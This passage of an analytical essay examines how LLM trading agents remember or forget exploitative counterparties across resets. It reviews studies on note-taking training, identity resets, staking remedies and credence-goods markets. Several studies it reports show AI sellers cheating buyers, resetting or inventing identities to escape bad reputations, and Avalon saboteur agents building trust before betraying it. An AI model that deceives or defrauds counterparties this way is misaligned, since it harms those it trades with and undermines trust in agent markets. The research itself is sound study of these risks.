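Training can also teach a model what to put in its notes. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer questions about whole books with at most 20,000 tokens in its context. The model searches the book, reads passages and can save a note at any time. During training, when its context fills up, it keeps only the question, its instructions and its notes.

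The researchers first collected correct runs by a much larger model, GLM-5.3, and had that model insert notes afterwards, at the points where notes would have helped. They trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 6,000 of these runs. They then used reinforcement learning, with this reward for each attempt:

R = λ_F F + F(Y + λ_M M + λ_C[1 − (Y − p)²])

F is 1 if the answer has the right format and shows no sign of gaming the grader, Y is 1 if it is correct, and M is 1 if the notes meet simple standards, such as covering new work each time. p is the model's stated confidence, and the λ terms are weights. The algorithm gives the same credit to everything the model wrote during an attempt, so an early note is credited when the final answer is correct.

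Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. Part of the gain came from letting the trained model go back to an earlier note and try again when it was unsure. Without that option, accuracy was 42.4% after training by imitation alone, 57.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and 66.3% after both. Under reinforcement learning alone, within 20 training steps the model had almost stopped continuing into new contexts, presumably because it rarely wrote a note good enough to earn a reward. GPT-5.5 never wrote a note in this set-up, so a strong model doesn't necessarily keep useful notes without training.

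Zhang and colleagues tested only questions about books, whose text stays the same, while a dishonest supplier may change its story when a buyer becomes suspicious. They also gave the reward at the end of the same attempt in which the model writes the note. A warning about a dishonest supplier may save no money until the next episode, so training a buyer this way would require a reward that counts money over several episodes.

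### The same trick a hundred times

The value of a lasting record is easy to calculate. Suppose a counterparty offers an agent 20 trades in each of 100 episodes, and each trade loses the agent $10. An agent that notices the exploitation leaves after three straight losses, as in the earlier detection example.

| Agent | Loss per episode | Loss over 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Never notices | $200 | $20,000 |
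| Notices after three losses but forgets at each reset | $30 | $3,000 |
| Notices after three losses and remembers the counterparty | $30 in the first, then $0 | $30 |

An agent that notices the exploitation saves $17,000, and remembering it in later episodes saves another $2,970. But a permanent record also preserves the agent's mistakes. With the probabilities in the detection example, one in four partners the agent leaves at this point is honest. An agent with a record might never deal with that partner again, whereas an agent without one would give it another chance in the next episode.

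The $30 result assumes that the agent can recognise the counterparty. If the exploiter uses a new name in each episode, the loss returns to $3,000. If it changes its name after every third trade, just as the agent decides to stop dealing with that name, the agent loses the full $20,000. The exploiter needs 667 names to do this, and each brings in up to $30, so the scheme is profitable as long as a name costs less than $30.

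Running copies in parallel has the same effect as resetting the context. If an owner runs 100 copies of the agent at once with no shared record, each has to discover the exploiter for itself, and together they lose $3,000. Even with a shared record, they lose $1,000 if they all place a first order before any result comes in.

The agent can defend itself by learning about newcomers in general. If experience raises its starting probability that a newcomer is exploitative from 0.1 to 0.5, a single loss raises that probability to 0.75, which is high enough for the agent to leave. It then loses $10 per name, or $1,000 in total if the exploiter uses a new name in each episode. But it also drops 30% of honest newcomers after their first trade, because honest trades lose money 30% of the time.

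### Sellers who can start again

A new agent identity can cost very little to register. By October 2026, people had registered more than 550,000 in blockchain-based AI markets, according to *AgentValve* (2026). *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice facing a seller in such a market. The seller can keep its reputation and earn future profits, or cheat once and start again under a new or damaged name. Cheating pays if the immediate gain exceeds the future profit it gives up plus the cost of starting again. Suppose a seller holds $300 in prepaid orders. If cheating would cost it $500 in future business, it would earn more by delivering. If it could rebuild its reputation quickly and lose only $100, it would earn more by cheating. A good reputation doesn't guarantee that the seller will deliver, because it also brings in more prepaid orders to steal.

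Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether AI sellers would use this escape. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Every round, the researchers told each seller to imagine that fraud had earned it many bad reviews and asked whether it would reset its identity. On average, 63.4% of the answers were yes. In the market itself, sellers re-entered under a fresh reputation 10.6 times per run, out of 100 seller decisions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many sellers in the market had no bad record to escape and could re-enter only after a certain round.

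The study shows much less about buyers. They could see each seller's ratings, but they bought every item on offer at fixed prices, so sellers lost no sales from bad ratings and gained none from a new identity. Buying everything was not clearly a mistake. A buyer gained $4 from a genuine high-quality product and lost $4 on a fake, so a seller was worth avoiding only if it cheated more than half the time. In the runs that compared market rules, about 17% of the products advertised as high quality were fakes, so buying one gained about $2.60 on average.

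Lei and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't rely on buyers' memories and works even on the first trade under a new name. Sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake if it was false. An unchallenged fake earned $6 and an honest high-quality sale earned $4, so cheating on a staked claim became less profitable than honesty once buyers challenged more than a quarter of fakes. Fakes fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends another option, tying every agent's identity to a verified person or company so that others can see when several agents belong to the same owner. Without such a check, agents can make up identities. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), the AI sellers most willing to run a scam invented one to get past guarded buyers.

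### Buyers with a record of who cheated them

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) comes closest to testing how agents respond to repeated deception by counterparties they remember. In every round, four GPT-5.1 buyers each had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. Four GPT-5.1 sellers offered a full treatment that always worked and a cheap one that fixed only small problems. A seller could give the cheap treatment and charge for the full one. A solved problem was worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market earned $1.60.

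The model handled each decision separately and learned of earlier rounds only from a history that the software supplied, listing the prices, the buyer's choices and its payoffs. In half of the conditions, sellers kept the same labels for all 16 rounds, so a buyer could see who had cheated it. In the others, the labels changed. These are the four buyers' combined incomes in the market without restrictions on sellers:

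| Sellers' instructions | Recognisable sellers | Anonymous sellers | If buyers had stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | $55 | $160 | $102 |
| No stated goal | $184 | $103 | $102 |

When sellers maximised their own payoff, buyers kept returning and did worse with a record than without one. The full treatment always worked, so an unsolved problem proved that the seller had given the cheap one. Nearly all the sellers cheated, so switching between them wouldn't have helped, and buyers should have left the market. At a price of $5, a buyer whose seller always gives the cheap treatment breaks even on average, which is $1.60 worse than staying out. Erlei and Meub conclude that buyers looked mainly for low prices and paid little attention to the sellers' incentives.

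The record helped when sellers had no stated goal, partly because those sellers cheated somewhat less when buyers could recognise them. The benefit of a record therefore depends on how the other party responds to it, but this experiment covers only one model.

Deceivers can also exploit the trust that a record creates. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which some players are secret saboteurs. After each game, the agents wrote notes about one another to use in the next, and reputations formed. In 75% of games at a high reasoning setting, saboteurs helped early missions succeed to build trust, then sabotaged later ones. At a low setting, they did this in 36% of games. The game assigned roles at random each time, so an agent would have been wrong to conclude that the last game's saboteur was generally dishonest.

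### Whether losses still push agents towards coherence

The argument that exploitation will make capable agents coherent works only if losses can change the agent. In the money-pump story, the professor has the cyclic preferences, pays the money and remembers paying. With a language model agent, by contrast, the weights produce the preferences, the context holds the memory and the owner pays.

An agent that uses its record of the episode to stop a money pump changes its behaviour but not its cyclic preferences, so it may start paying again after a reset. An experimenter could check whether the underlying disposition has changed by asking for the agent's preferences in a fresh context before and after the episode.

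Across episodes, the pressure has to act through people. The operator must record the loss, trace it to the counterparty and the agent's behaviour rather than to a shortage, and decide to act. If operators record half of their losses and correctly trace a third of those, only $500 of every $3,000 they lose gives them a reason to act. They may then choose a remedy that doesn't change the model, such as a price ceiling. Once the ceiling stops the losses, they no longer have a reason to ask the developer for a more coherent model.

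Operators can also switch to a model that makes more money, and developers will notice which models sell. This creates selection pressure for profit, and for coherence only where incoherence loses money. An agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing because of them if nobody offers it the series of trades that would exploit them. A perfectly coherent agent that overpays for drinks may be replaced by a less coherent one that compares prices.

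Defenders of the argument can reply that resets are a temporary limitation. An agent with lasting memory can honour its earlier choices and remember who cheated it across every episode. Goldstein's single-context agent would then last as long as its memory does. If "the agent" means the model together with its files, its disposition has changed even though its weights haven't. Continual training would also change the weights after each loss.

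This reply shows that the agent is again under pressure, but not what the pressure will produce. The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied used their memories mainly to fix particular failures, which falls far short of forming consistent preferences. Continual training can even make an agent easier to exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner updated its weights after every game, and its opponent used those updates to push the learner's score close to the worst possible.
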